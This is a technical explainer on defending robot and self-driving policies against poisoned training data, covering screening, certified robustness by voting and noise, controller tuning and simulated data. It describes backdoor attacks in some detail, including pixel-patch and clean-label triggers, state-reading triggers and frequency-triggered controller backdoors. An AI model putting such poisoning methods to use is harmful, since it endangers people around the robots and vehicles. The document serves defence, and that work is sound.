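Few, if any, published methods from 2025 or 2026 seem to screen robot or driving episodes for poison before training. Bühler and Schutera leave this screening to future work and ask how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect as datasets grow. Several newer defenses for VLAs instead run while the robot is operating.

The methods for screening photographs depend on classes, and most policies have none. A VLA such as the one in *TrapVLA* (2026) learns to reproduce recorded actions, each a series of continuous values, with no classes such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". SCR finds the poisoned class by comparing it with the others, so treating the whole dataset as one class would leave nothing to compare. When Yang and colleagues removed that comparison, false alarms rose from 2% or less to between 47% and 63%.

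Sorting actions into groups, such as left, straight and right, would restore some of the structure, but the "left" group would still contain gentle bends, junctions and overtaking. This variety makes σ² large, so the spectral guarantee needs a wider gap. If the developer treated the dataset as one class and each episode as one example, the guarantee would need a gap of about 25σ to cover three poisoned episodes in 323.

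Another problem is that a frame's nearest neighbours usually come from its own episode, so a poisoned frame appears to have plenty of support. In an episode of 460 frames, for example, the nearest neighbours of frame 200 are usually frames 199 and 201. The smolVLA poison is the extreme case because all its frames are identical, so the distance between them is zero. When searching for neighbours, the developer should exclude frames from the same episode, and preferably from the same contributor. It then makes sense to measure how far the recorded action is from the most similar action among the neighbours, rather than from their average, because if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into it.

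A clean-label attack would pass even that comparison. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to frames from a racing game in which the driver was accelerating, and left every action unchanged. With 2.3% of the frames altered, the policy accelerated 96% of the time when it saw the square, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Its average score in ordinary driving was 839, compared with 841 for the unpoisoned policy. Because the driver was accelerating in every altered frame, checks on physics and on neighbouring actions would not detect the altered frames. The game has only five possible actions, so a developer could at least group the frames by action and inspect the features of each group.

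Poison can also be spread over an episode so that no single frame looks wrong. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes backdoors in VLAs as failures of whole trajectories, not of single labels. Screening therefore has to score longer stretches, but averaging over too long a stretch can hide the poison. Suppose 20 poisoned frames in an episode of 460 each get a suspicion score of 10, and the rest get 1. The episode's average is only 1.4. If the developer scores 23 separate windows of 20 frames, the poisoned window can stand out. However, if each clean window independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, 21% of clean episodes would have at least one false alarm.

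Two older methods might be worth adapting. Gupta and Passerone describe De-Pois, which trains a second model on trusted data and flags examples on which the two models disagree. Its tests included an attack on a model that predicts numbers instead of classes. A robotics team could train a small policy on a few dozen episodes it recorded itself and look for uploads whose actions differ sharply from the policy's predictions. Gupta and Passerone also describe PatchSearch, which looks for small visible patches in unlabelled images. It might find the red square but would not find a trigger word or a starting position.

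### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 clips, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of the poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Those rates are about as good as the best results on photographs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

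Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged clips, or 9%, are poisoned. The detector is accurate, but clean clips outnumber poisoned ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on clean clips produces most of the flags.

The developer could delete everything flagged. That would remove only 1% of the clean data, but detectors tend to flag unusual clips, and some of these will be rare scenes that the fleet took months to find. It would also leave one poisoned clip in the data. A single poisoned episode did serious damage in the smolVLA experiment, whereas the 57 poisoned images left in the CIFAR-10 test had almost no effect. The experiments don't establish a general number of poisoned examples that is safe to miss.

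Adding a second detector with the same error rates can reduce either mistaken deletions or missed poisoned clips. If the developer deletes only clips that both detectors flag, the deletions include about 98 poisoned clips and 10 clean ones, so 91% are correct. If a flag from either detector is enough, the chance of missing a given poisoned clip falls to 1 in 10,000, but the number of clean clips flagged rises to about 1,990. Both results assume that the detectors make independent mistakes, but two detectors that both react to unusual features will often flag the same clean clips, such as footage of a snowstorm.

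Developers also need to know their own detector's error rates, which they can't get from published figures for photographs. They can estimate the catch rate by planting harmless test poison in a private copy of the data. If the detector finds all of 100 planted clips, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of clips poisoned in that way. The result doesn't apply to other triggers.

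### What human reviewers can add

Screening makes review practical. At 20 seconds each, the 1,098 flagged clips take about six hours to review, while the whole archive would take 556 hours. Reviewers can judge things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a swerve was sensible or whether the robot followed the instruction.

Reviewers can miss triggers that are hard or impossible to see. In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks, the trigger was a single grey pixel in a picture of an aeroplane, which could pass for part of a cloud. The starting-position trigger in *State Backdoor* is a subtle change in the robot's own state readings, as *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) points out, so a reviewer who only watches the video is very unlikely to spot it. Plotting the joint angles next to the video would help, but only if the reviewer knew which angles were normal.

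Reviewers therefore shouldn't release a flagged clip just because it looks fine. If they recognise only half of the 99 poisoned clips that the detector flagged and release the rest, about 50 go back into the training set, while the detector itself missed only one. It is safer to release a clip only when someone can explain why the detector flagged it, for instance because it shows the first snow in the archive. Reviewers also get tired when nine flags in ten are false. Mixing in a few clips that are known to be poisoned shows how many they miss.

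Reviewers do better with groups of clips than with single ones. A yellow square on one sign looks like litter, but the same square on eleven signs from one contributor looks deliberate. Grouping flagged clips by contributor also helps find poison the detector missed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest account with 200 clips should have about two flagged. If an account that size has 40 flagged, the developer can quarantine all its uploads, including those that passed. An attacker who uses a new account for every clip leaves no such pattern.

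## Train so that a few missed poisoned examples cannot change the outcome

Screening will miss some poisoned examples, so developers can also use training methods that give a few such examples little influence on the model. Some of these methods come with a robustness certificate, a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size can change a given output.

### What a certificate covers

When a classifier reads a photograph as a stop sign, a certificate for 25 added examples proves that it would have given the same answer whichever 25 examples an attacker had added to the training data. The proof holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a new attack can cut a screening method's catch rate from 100% to zero.

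*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) limits the size of an attack in four ways: how many training examples the attacker alters, how far they change each example's input, how far they change its label, and how far they change the input to the finished system. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds any of these limits. It also assumes the attacker can't insert new examples, so it wouldn't apply to a contributor who uploads new episodes.

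The fourth limit matters for backdoors. A certificate for a photograph of a clean stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign with a yellow square on it, because the input is different. To cover the second photograph, the developer must either certify it too or use a joint certificate, which covers poisoned training data and small changes to the input together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives joint certificates, but its experiments use only handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

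A certificate also doesn't show that the output is correct. If a classifier misreads snowy signs because its training data included too few of them, the misreading can still have a certificate.

### Split the data and let the models vote

Rose and Oprea call voting the most popular way to get a certificate. In its simplest form, partition aggregation, the developer takes three steps:

1. Use a hash of each example to assign it to one of k separate parts.
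2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. Run all k models on each new input and take the most common answer.

Adding or removing an example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Let the winning answer have n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. The worst a poisoned example can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r poisoned examples, the winner still has at least n₁ − r votes and the runner-up has at most n₂ + r. The answer is therefore safe as long as

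n₁ − r > n₂ + r, or r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "stop", 20 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote "warning". With 24 poisoned examples, "stop" still wins, at worst by 46 votes to 44. A 25th could tie the vote at 45 each, so the certificate covers 25 examples if ties go to "stop" and 24 if they go to "speed limit".

Overwriting one example can affect two parts, because the new content may hash to a different part, so one part loses an example and another gains one. The same vote then tolerates only 12 overwritten examples.

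The main cost is that each model sees only 1% of the data. If each model trains on m examples, the whole dataset has N = km. Since r can't exceed k/2, the certified share is limited to

r / N ≤ 1 / (2m)

A policy that needs 50 episodes to learn a task can therefore never be certified against more than 1% poison, even if all the models agree. The developer must also run k models at once. This takes little compute for a small sign classifier, but running 100 copies of a VLA in a car is probably impractical.

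*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) measured this trade-off on network data. Using more parts lowered accuracy but reduced the errors that the attacker wanted. Those errors stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the data poisoned, and reached 28% when 40% was poisoned. By the formula above, no certificate could cover 15% poisoning unless each model trained on three examples or fewer. The result shows resistance to the attack tested but does not prove resistance to others.

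Splitting also weakens what the models learn from rare events, as does any method that stops a few bad episodes from changing a policy. If an archive has five recordings of a sofa in the road, at most five of the 100 models will train on any of them. The rest may outvote those five, and the vehicle would keep driving. That vote could still be certified as robust to poisoning.

The drawback is smaller if the developer trusts the recordings and doubts only the labels, for example because a labelling firm supplied them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a version for this case. This version sorts the data into parts without looking at the labels, so an attacker who changes a label can't move an example to another part. All the models can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only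 the labels need to be split between them.

Shared steps can invalidate the proof. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes this problem in software that writes programs to fit examples. If the software also took constants from possibly corrupted examples, one bad example could affect several parts. In robotics, the shared step might be computing a scaling factor for the actions, sampling weights or a duplicate filter from the whole dataset. A shared pretrained model is another weak point, because poison in it reaches every vote.

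### Keep episodes together and take a median

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to examples that aren't independent, provided that poisoning one object can affect only one part. For recordings, frames from the same episode must therefore stay in the same part, so that a poisoned episode affects only that part. If a developer instead scattered the 460 frames of one poisoned episode at random among 100 parts, about 99 parts would receive at least one.

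Splitting by contributor gives more protection against someone who uploads many episodes. The 230 poisoned episodes that Bühler and Schutera estimated for the LeRobot collection would reach about 90 of 100 parts if the developer assigned episodes at random. If they all came from one account and the developer assigned whole accounts, they would reach only one part. Even if an upload limit forced the attacker to use 23 accounts, the poison could corrupt at most 23 models, just within what the 70-to-20 vote tolerates. But each model may learn from only a few laboratories, so the models will probably disagree more often and the vote margins will shrink.

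Voting also needs answers that can match exactly. A hundred driving models may produce a hundred slightly different steering angles, each with one vote. Averaging the angles gives no useful protection, because one corrupted model can pull the average as far as its output range allows. A median works better. Suppose seven models propose these angles:

1.6°, 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1°, 2.3°, 2.6°

The median is 2.0°. If poison changed the last angle to 40°, the average would jump from 2.0° to 7.4°, but the median would stay the same. In general, for an odd number of models with sorted outputs a₁ to aₖ and middle position c = (k + 1)/2, the median without the poison must satisfy

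a₍c−r₎ ≤ clean median ≤ a₍c+r₎

With two corrupted models, the median lies between the second and sixth values, 1.8° and 2.3°, so the certificate covers a range instead of one exact action. Even a narrow range can matter. At 15 metres per second, an extra 0.3° of steering would move the delivery van about 0.8 metres sideways in two seconds if nothing corrected it.

If four models steer left around an obstacle and three steer right, one corrupted model can switch the median from left to right. The certified range then includes driving straight into the obstacle. For a robot arm, taking the median of each joint separately can also produce a pose that none of the models proposed.

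*CertVLA* (2026) points out that certifying by exact agreement doesn't suit a VLA's continuous sequences of actions, and that a certificate for one prediction doesn't cover the situations the robot reaches later.

### Limit how far one episode can move the policy

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether a particular person's record is in a dataset. If adding or removing a record barely changes the range of models that training might produce, an attacker can't achieve much by altering that record. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to certify policies trained on fixed logs.

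Their method protects either single transitions or whole trajectories. A transition is one step in the log, and a trajectory is an episode. For each update, the trajectory version works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of trajectories.
2. Train a temporary copy of the policy on each one and record how far its parameters move.
3. Scale down any movement larger than a fixed limit C.
4. Average the movements, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the policy.

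Because of step 3, a trajectory with 2,000 poisoned steps can't move the policy further in one update than any other trajectory can. The noise in step 4 hides much of the remaining influence.

Let J(π) be the expected total reward, or return, of a policy trained on clean data, and let b be the highest possible return. If an attacker changes up to r trajectories, the poisoned policy's expected return satisfies

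J(π_poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · ( J(π) − bδ )

The numbers ε and δ measure how much those r changes can affect the training result, so both grow with r and shrink with more noise. With invented values of J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed return is 48.5.

To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and have them vote on each action. They certify an action if the poison's possible effect is too small for the runner-up to overtake it. This guarantee applies only when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions.

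The researchers tested it on two Atari games, Freeway (976 trajectories) and Breakout (3,648 trajectories). They compared it with COPA, a 2022 method that applies partition aggregation to reinforcement learning. The results below are for DQN, one of the two learning algorithms they used. The last column shows the certified number averaged over all steps in the test games.

| Game | Training | Average return | Poisoned trajectories tolerated per action |
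|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No certificate |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The strongest certificates reduced the return by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With the other algorithm, C51, the highest noise level reduced the return in Breakout by 74%. At a similar return, the new method gives much stronger certificates than COPA in Freeway but only slightly stronger ones in Breakout.

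For total return, the certificate guaranteed at least half the normal performance with about 70 trajectories (7.17%) poisoned in Freeway and about 75 (2.05%) in Breakout. Liu and colleagues give COPA's equivalent for Freeway as 0.008%. That is less than one of the 976 Freeway trajectories, so the two Freeway percentages probably come from datasets of different sizes.

The guarantee on total return also works for continuous actions. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, medium noise lowered the return from 96.5 to 87.0. Liu and colleagues then attacked the noisy training by reversing the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories:

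| Trajectories poisoned | Return after the attack | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 400 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The harm from poisoning stayed well below the guaranteed limit. The gap could mean that the proof overestimates the possible harm or that a cleverer attack would do more.

A guarantee on average return is weak protection for a car, because half the normal return might mean that every trip takes longer, or that the car drives perfectly on some trips and crashes on others.

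### Attackers who watch each update

When a company retrains its policies regularly, attackers can study each release before submitting more poison. If the company retrains from scratch each time, a partition certificate still applies, because it covers any r examples, however the attacker chose them. But the poison accumulates, so an attacker who adds two examples a month would exceed a limit of 25 in the thirteenth month.

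Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied models that keep learning from a stream of data. At each step, the next example has a fixed chance of coming from an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and its whole history. The method assumes the attacker chooses each example to maximise long-run damage, and calculates an upper bound on that damage. The developer can then choose the learning rate, noise or regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) that best balances ordinary error against the bound.

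Bose and colleagues calculated bounds for classifiers with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded those bounds. They tested simple problems, such as estimating an average and separating two kinds of image with a linear classifier. They left deep learning to future work, so the method can't yet certify a driving policy that learns continuously.

### Poison in the controller

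Certificates are easier to obtain for a vehicle's control stage, which often uses a PID controller with just three adjustable numbers:

command = K_p × error + K_i × accumulated error + K_d × rate of change of error

The error might be the difference between the actual and desired distance to the car ahead. LQR, another common type, multiplies several measurements by numbers chosen to minimise a cost function. Engineers can tune both types from recorded operating data, which an attacker might have altered.

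*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that such data can plant a backdoor. The poisoned controller drives normally but overreacts to disturbances that repeat at one frequency. An attacker can create these disturbances by speeding up and slowing down ahead of the victim, or by placing patches on the road that disrupt lane detection.

In a driving simulator, the attack on cruise control caused a crash in every test when the attacker's car accelerated and braked at 3.5 to 5 m/s². Gentler manoeuvres caused crashes in 33% of tests with PID and 78% with LQR. The lane-keeping attack pushed the car into the next lane by 62% of its width with PID and 43% with LQR. The same manoeuvres and patches caused no crashes or lane departures with clean controllers. On small robotic vehicles, the cruise-control attack succeeded in half the trials with the mildest manoeuvre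 and in all trials with the two stronger ones.

Burbano and colleagues tested two defenses. Regularisation penalises large values during tuning. The table shows how strongly each poisoned controller amplified the worst rhythm. The figures are converted from decibels to ratios, so 1 means no amplification.

| Controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
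| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The paper gives two values for the poisoned LQR lane-keeping controller, equivalent to 1.9 and 2.5. The second column also shows the best result from a range of penalty strengths, and a developer who didn't know about the attack might choose a less effective strength.

Regularisation failed for LQR cruise control because it penalises intermediate quantities rather than the controller's final numbers, and later calculations can still produce a controller with a sharp peak. For PID, the penalty acts directly on the final numbers, but a very strong one would push all three towards zero and leave a controller that barely responds.

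The second defense, robust optimisation for LQR, limits the peak itself. If the attacker changed each recorded value by at most ε, the clean data must lie within ε of the data the developer has. The method looks for the controller that performs best on the recorded data while keeping amplification below a chosen limit γ for every dataset in that range:

minimise cost(K), subject to peak amplification < γ for every allowed change

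The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, replaces the infinitely many allowed changes with one condition that standard software can solve. The guarantee holds even if the attacker altered every value slightly, but a single change larger than ε voids it. Partition aggregation instead allows changes of any size, but only to a few examples.

This defense has less experimental evidence than the attack. Burbano and colleagues show a plot in which the dangerous peak disappears from an LQR cruise controller's response. They also report that the attacker couldn't cause crashes in several simulations, but they don't give crash counts. The proof also relies on a simplified linear model of the vehicle.

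### How certified sizes compare with real attacks

The best certificates are large enough to cover some demonstrated attacks, if only the numbers are compared. Three poisoned episodes stopped the smolVLA arm from working, while the Freeway certificate covers 102 trajectories for an average action. Those 102 trajectories are about 10% of the data, similar to the poisoning rate in several driving attacks. But the strongest DQN certificate for Breakout covers about 0.5%, half the rate that Huang and colleagues used to make simulated robots do the attacker's task.

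These comparisons make the certificates look better than they should, because the certified policies play simple games, while the attacks worked on VLAs, lane detectors and real arms. Protecting the smolVLA arm against three poisoned episodes with a median would require at least seven models, each trained on about 46 of the 323 episodes. Training on all 320 clean episodes gave a success rate of only about 50%, so models trained on the smaller sets would probably do much worse. The certificate would also cover only the fine-tuning data, not the data used for pretraining.

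No published certificate appears to cover poisoned training data for a full-size driving model or VLA. *CertVLA* protects an already trained robot against visual attacks, which is a different problem. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process directly and suggests combining this with voting in future work.

Developers can still use certificates for smaller parts of a system. A sign classifier or a stop-or-continue check has few possible answers and may be small enough to run many times. The check could stop a VLA from moving when the vote is that someone is in the robot's path. Poison could still make the robot drop a part or put it in the wrong place, since the certificate would cover only the decision to stop.

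## Add data for conditions the recordings lack

Keeping poison out of the archive doesn't help with situations that nobody recorded. The delivery van's coverage table has no animals on rainy nights, so the van may hit a deer on one even if every clip is genuine. When a search of the fleet logs turns up too few real examples, developers alter existing recordings, stage new ones or generate scenes by computer. The best choice depends on what is missing:

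| What the recordings lack | What to add | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise and bad weather | Altered copies of real images and lidar scans | The altered copies don't resemble real weather |
| Deliberately misleading inputs | Worst-case changes calculated during training | Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls |
| Situations the expert never got into | Recoveries, and expert labels for the policy's own mistakes | The policy also learns the mistake |
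| New places and objects | Varied simulation or generated scenes | Actions that work in simulation fail on the real machine |

### Fog, snow and failing sensors

Altering recordings is the cheapest option. Software imitates sensor noise by adding random values to the pixels or moving each lidar point by a few centimetres. It imitates a failed sensor by blanking out the camera or lidar stream in some training examples, so the policy learns to operate with the remaining sensors.

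Fog is harder because its effect depends on distance. The usual formula for a camera pixel is

I′ = I · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

Here I is the original brightness, d is the distance to the object, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. At β = 0.03 per metre, only 22% of the light from a stop sign 50 metres away reaches the camera. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the sensor receives only about 5% of the normal return. Software that adds the same grey haze to the whole image is inaccurate, because it fades a sign at 5 metres as much as one at 50. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) cites simulators that add physically based fog and snow to real lidar scans.

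Recent benchmarks suggest that snow is a bigger problem than fog. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applied three visual corruptions to the images that six driving models received, and snow did the most damage on average. The paper then tested a method that adjusts the model while it drives, without new training data. The table shows how much of the damage this undid:

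| Corruption | Loss in path accuracy undone | Increase in collisions undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, highest severity | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

In fog, the planned paths moved much closer to the recorded ones, but more than three-quarters of the extra collisions remained. A developer who measured only path accuracy would overestimate the improvement.

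Software also has trouble judging how bad the snow is. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset with 12 kinds of corruption at graded severity, includes a baseline model that scores how degraded an image is. Its scores correlated fairly well with the true severity for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but poorly for snow (0.29) and not at all for sensor noise (−0.16). A developer who used a model like this to search the archive for snowy clips, or to send the car a warning, would miss many bad cases.

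Vision-language-action models also receive instructions, which can be corrupted. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) describes a benchmark that degrades camera images and lidar scans from the nuScenes dataset and garbles the text prompts, for instance with wrong characters, missing fragments or distracting conversation. Developers can add the same kinds of errors to training instructions. But the benchmark's corruptions are artificial, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle real bad weather.

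### Inputs designed to mislead

Random noise is poor preparation for an attacker, who looks for the change that does the most harm. Adversarial training looks for the same change during training:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

For each image x with correct label y, the inner part finds the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's error. The outer part then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered image. Finding δ usually takes several small steps, each of which requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

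Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a sign classifier can use either a faint texture, which identifies 97% of ordinary signs correctly, or the sign's outline, which identifies 90%. An attacker can change the texture without exceeding ε, but can't change the outline. Ordinary training favours the texture, which gives 97% accuracy on ordinary signs and perhaps 0% under attack. Adversarial training favours the outline, which gives 90% in both cases. With these invented numbers, the second classifier reads more signs correctly only if attackers alter more than about 7% of them. Even below that rate, it could be the better choice, because an attacker will pick the signs where a misreading is most dangerous.

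The training protects only against the changes it allows for. Training that limits how much each pixel can change doesn't cover the mirror that made a 30 km/h sign look like an 80 km/h sign, because reflected sunlight changes some pixels drastically. Much of the research comes from outside robotics. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 115 concern defenses, and only 33 of those deal specifically with autonomous systems.

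### Why small errors grow

Transformed images don't help a policy that drifts into a situation its teacher never entered. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings rarely show the view from half a metre to the left. If a small steering error takes the van there, the unfamiliar view makes the next error more likely, and the van drifts further.

A worst-case calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a policy makes mistakes at an average rate of e per step on the expert's drives, which last T steps. Each step off the path costs 1, and the policy never gets back after a mistake. The most expensive time to go wrong is at the start. If all the errors fall on the first step, the chance of a mistake there is eT, and it costs T steps:

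expected extra cost ≤ eT × T = eT²

With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this comes to 100 steps. At ten steps per second, the van spends on average ten seconds of a 100-second drive off the path, even though the policy copies the expert correctly 99.99% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the average is about half that, because later mistakes leave less of the drive to spend off the path. Real policies often recover by themselves, so these figures are upper limits.

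DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", lowers the limit by collecting expert answers for the situations the policy gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record what it observes.
3. Ask the expert what the correct action was at each step.
4. Add these pairs to the training set, retrain, and repeat.

The limit on the extra cost is then roughly

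u × eT

where e is now the error rate in the situations the policy reaches. The recovery factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same numbers as before, the limit is 0.1u. If the expert needs 20 steps to return the van to its lane, u is 20 and the limit is 2 instead of 100. If the mistake puts the van in a ditch, u can be as high as 1,000, and DAgger's limit is no better than before. The policy may also find it harder to reach an error rate of 0.0001, because it now has more varied situations to learn.

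Step 2 is dangerous on a public road because it puts a half-trained policy in control. Developers can do it in a simulator or on a closed track, or they can have a safety driver take over and use the driver's corrections as labels. Experts are also less reliable when labeling steering from video than when driving a real car, because they can't feel how the vehicle responds.

### Record the way back

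Recovery demonstrations provide some of the same data without letting the policy drive. An operator places the van off-centre, or the gripper beside the object, and records the correction. The recording should start after the deliberate error, or the policy will learn to make the error as well.

Developers can also create these examples from existing drives. Suppose the van is travelling at 15 metres per second on a straight road with the wheels at 0°. Software can shift the camera image to show the view from half a metre to the left. It must also change the steering label to about 0.2° right, which would bring the van back to the centre in two seconds. If the label stayed at 0°, the example would teach the policy to keep driving off-centre.

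Another way is to have software add small random changes to the operator's commands, which the operator then corrects for. The training data must contain the action the operator chose, not the altered command the machine carried out. The changes should be about as large as the trained policy's errors, because smaller ones won't take the machine into the situations where the policy needs examples of how to recover.

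Filtering demonstrations by success can remove these recoveries. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, trained a robot hand to pick objects off a moving belt and sort them by colour. They discarded failed attempts, so their 100 real demonstrations contained few recoveries. In one run of a policy also trained on simulated data, the robot missed an object, then chased it along the belt and completed the pick. The chase was fast and direct, which was typical of the simulated demonstrations. The researchers think the policy learned this correction from simulation, though they say such attributions are hard to prove.

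Reinforcement learning in a simulator lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a VLA on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations of inserting a peg. The real robot succeeded 32.5% of the time after imitation alone and 42.5% when training also included reinforcement learning. Practice at recovering may explain some of the gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

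### Vary the simulator and mix in real data

To prepare a policy for new places, developers can vary the simulator's settings in every episode, which is known as domain randomisation. For the van, these might include the road texture, the sun's position, the camera's mounting angle and the friction of the tyres. The policy learns to minimise its average error over all the settings ξ:

min over θ: E_ξ[ L(θ; ξ) ]

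The variation must be wide enough that the real world looks like one more variant, but too much can make the policy overly cautious. For instance, a van that can't tell ice from dry asphalt may drive everywhere as if the road were icy.

Most teams then train on simulated and real data together. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual objective:

L = αL_sim + (1 − α)L_real

The ratio α is the probability that a training example comes from the simulator. With 100 real and 1,500 simulated episodes of equal length, drawing examples at random gives α = 0.94. If α is set to 0.5, training uses each real episode 15 times as often as each simulated one.

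Liu and colleagues measured the benefit by running each policy 50 times on the real sorting robot. In 26 of these runs, they changed the lighting, belt speed or objects in ways that the simulated data covered but the real demonstrations did not.

| Training data | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 52% |
| The same, plus 1,500 from a rough simulator | 58% |
| The same, plus 1,500 from a carefully matched simulator | 86% |

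The rough simulator added only three successes in 50 runs, which could be luck. For the matched simulator, the team measured the objects' masses, calibrated the cameras, fitted the simulated motor control to the real robot's responses, and based the simulated motions on human demonstrations. The better physics and cameras raised success by 18 percentage points on average, and the human-like motions by 10. The gap between 52% and 86% is unlikely to be chance, but the team knew the test conditions when they built the simulated data, so the result gives little evidence about conditions nobody thought to simulate.

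Adding simulated data doesn't always help much. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on 100 real demonstrations per task plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones. The robot completed 28 of 60 real trials with the smaller simulated set and 32 with the larger. On one of the three tasks, training on simulated data alone did better than either mixture. The paper suggests that visual differences between the simulator and the real world may limit the benefit of combining the two kinds of data.

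### Choose which simulated demonstrations to use

Choosing which simulated demonstrations to add can matter more than how many are added. In the TUCO experiment, training on the ten real demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 16.7% on the real robot. Adding all the simulated demonstrations raised the average to 25.8%, with a gain of only 2.5 percentage points on the peg-insertion task. Adding a selected half of them instead raised the average to 85.8%.

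TUCO starts from the influence estimates that CUPID uses. For each simulated demonstration i, it estimates how much that demonstration would raise the probability of each recorded run on the real robot. With three successful runs, the estimates for three demonstrations might be:

| Demonstration | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

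CUPID ranks by the total, so it can't choose between these three and may pick both A and B, which support the same run. Once TUCO has picked A, it prefers C, because C supports a run that A doesn't. At each step it picks the demonstration with the highest value of

utility + λ × added coverage

Utility is the total in the last column, and added coverage measures how much the demonstration's pattern of effects differs from the patterns of those already chosen. TUCO puts both on a common scale and sets λ to 0.2, so utility counts for more. It also excludes demonstrations whose effects are nearly unrelated to success, because they could look valuable just by being different.

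Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer between two simulators. Using the whole pool of source demonstrations helped on one task, helped slightly on another and hurt on a third. Their real-robot test was unusual because the ten "real demonstrations" were successful runs by a policy already trained in simulation. A team without such a policy would have to record its own demonstrations. The other robot results here also come from teams testing their own methods, and nobody seems to have independently replicated TUCO yet.

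### Generated driving scenes

Self-driving companies increasingly generate scenes with world models, which learn from video how a scene looks and changes. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or other drivers' behaviour. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The company says such simulations prepare its software for rare events, but it gives no figures comparing training with and without the simulations.

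*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from NVIDIA and reports measurements for it. The system starts with a real clip's map and the positions of its vehicles. A language model rewrites the clip's description for different weather, a video model generates the new scene, and another model rejects clips with visible faults. The lane markings and vehicles stay where they were, so the original labels should still fit.

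The team trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips and tested it on 2,800 other clips. This table gives the F1 score, which combines missed lanes and false detections and has a maximum of 1:

| Training data | All clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Plus simple image transformations | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Plus generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

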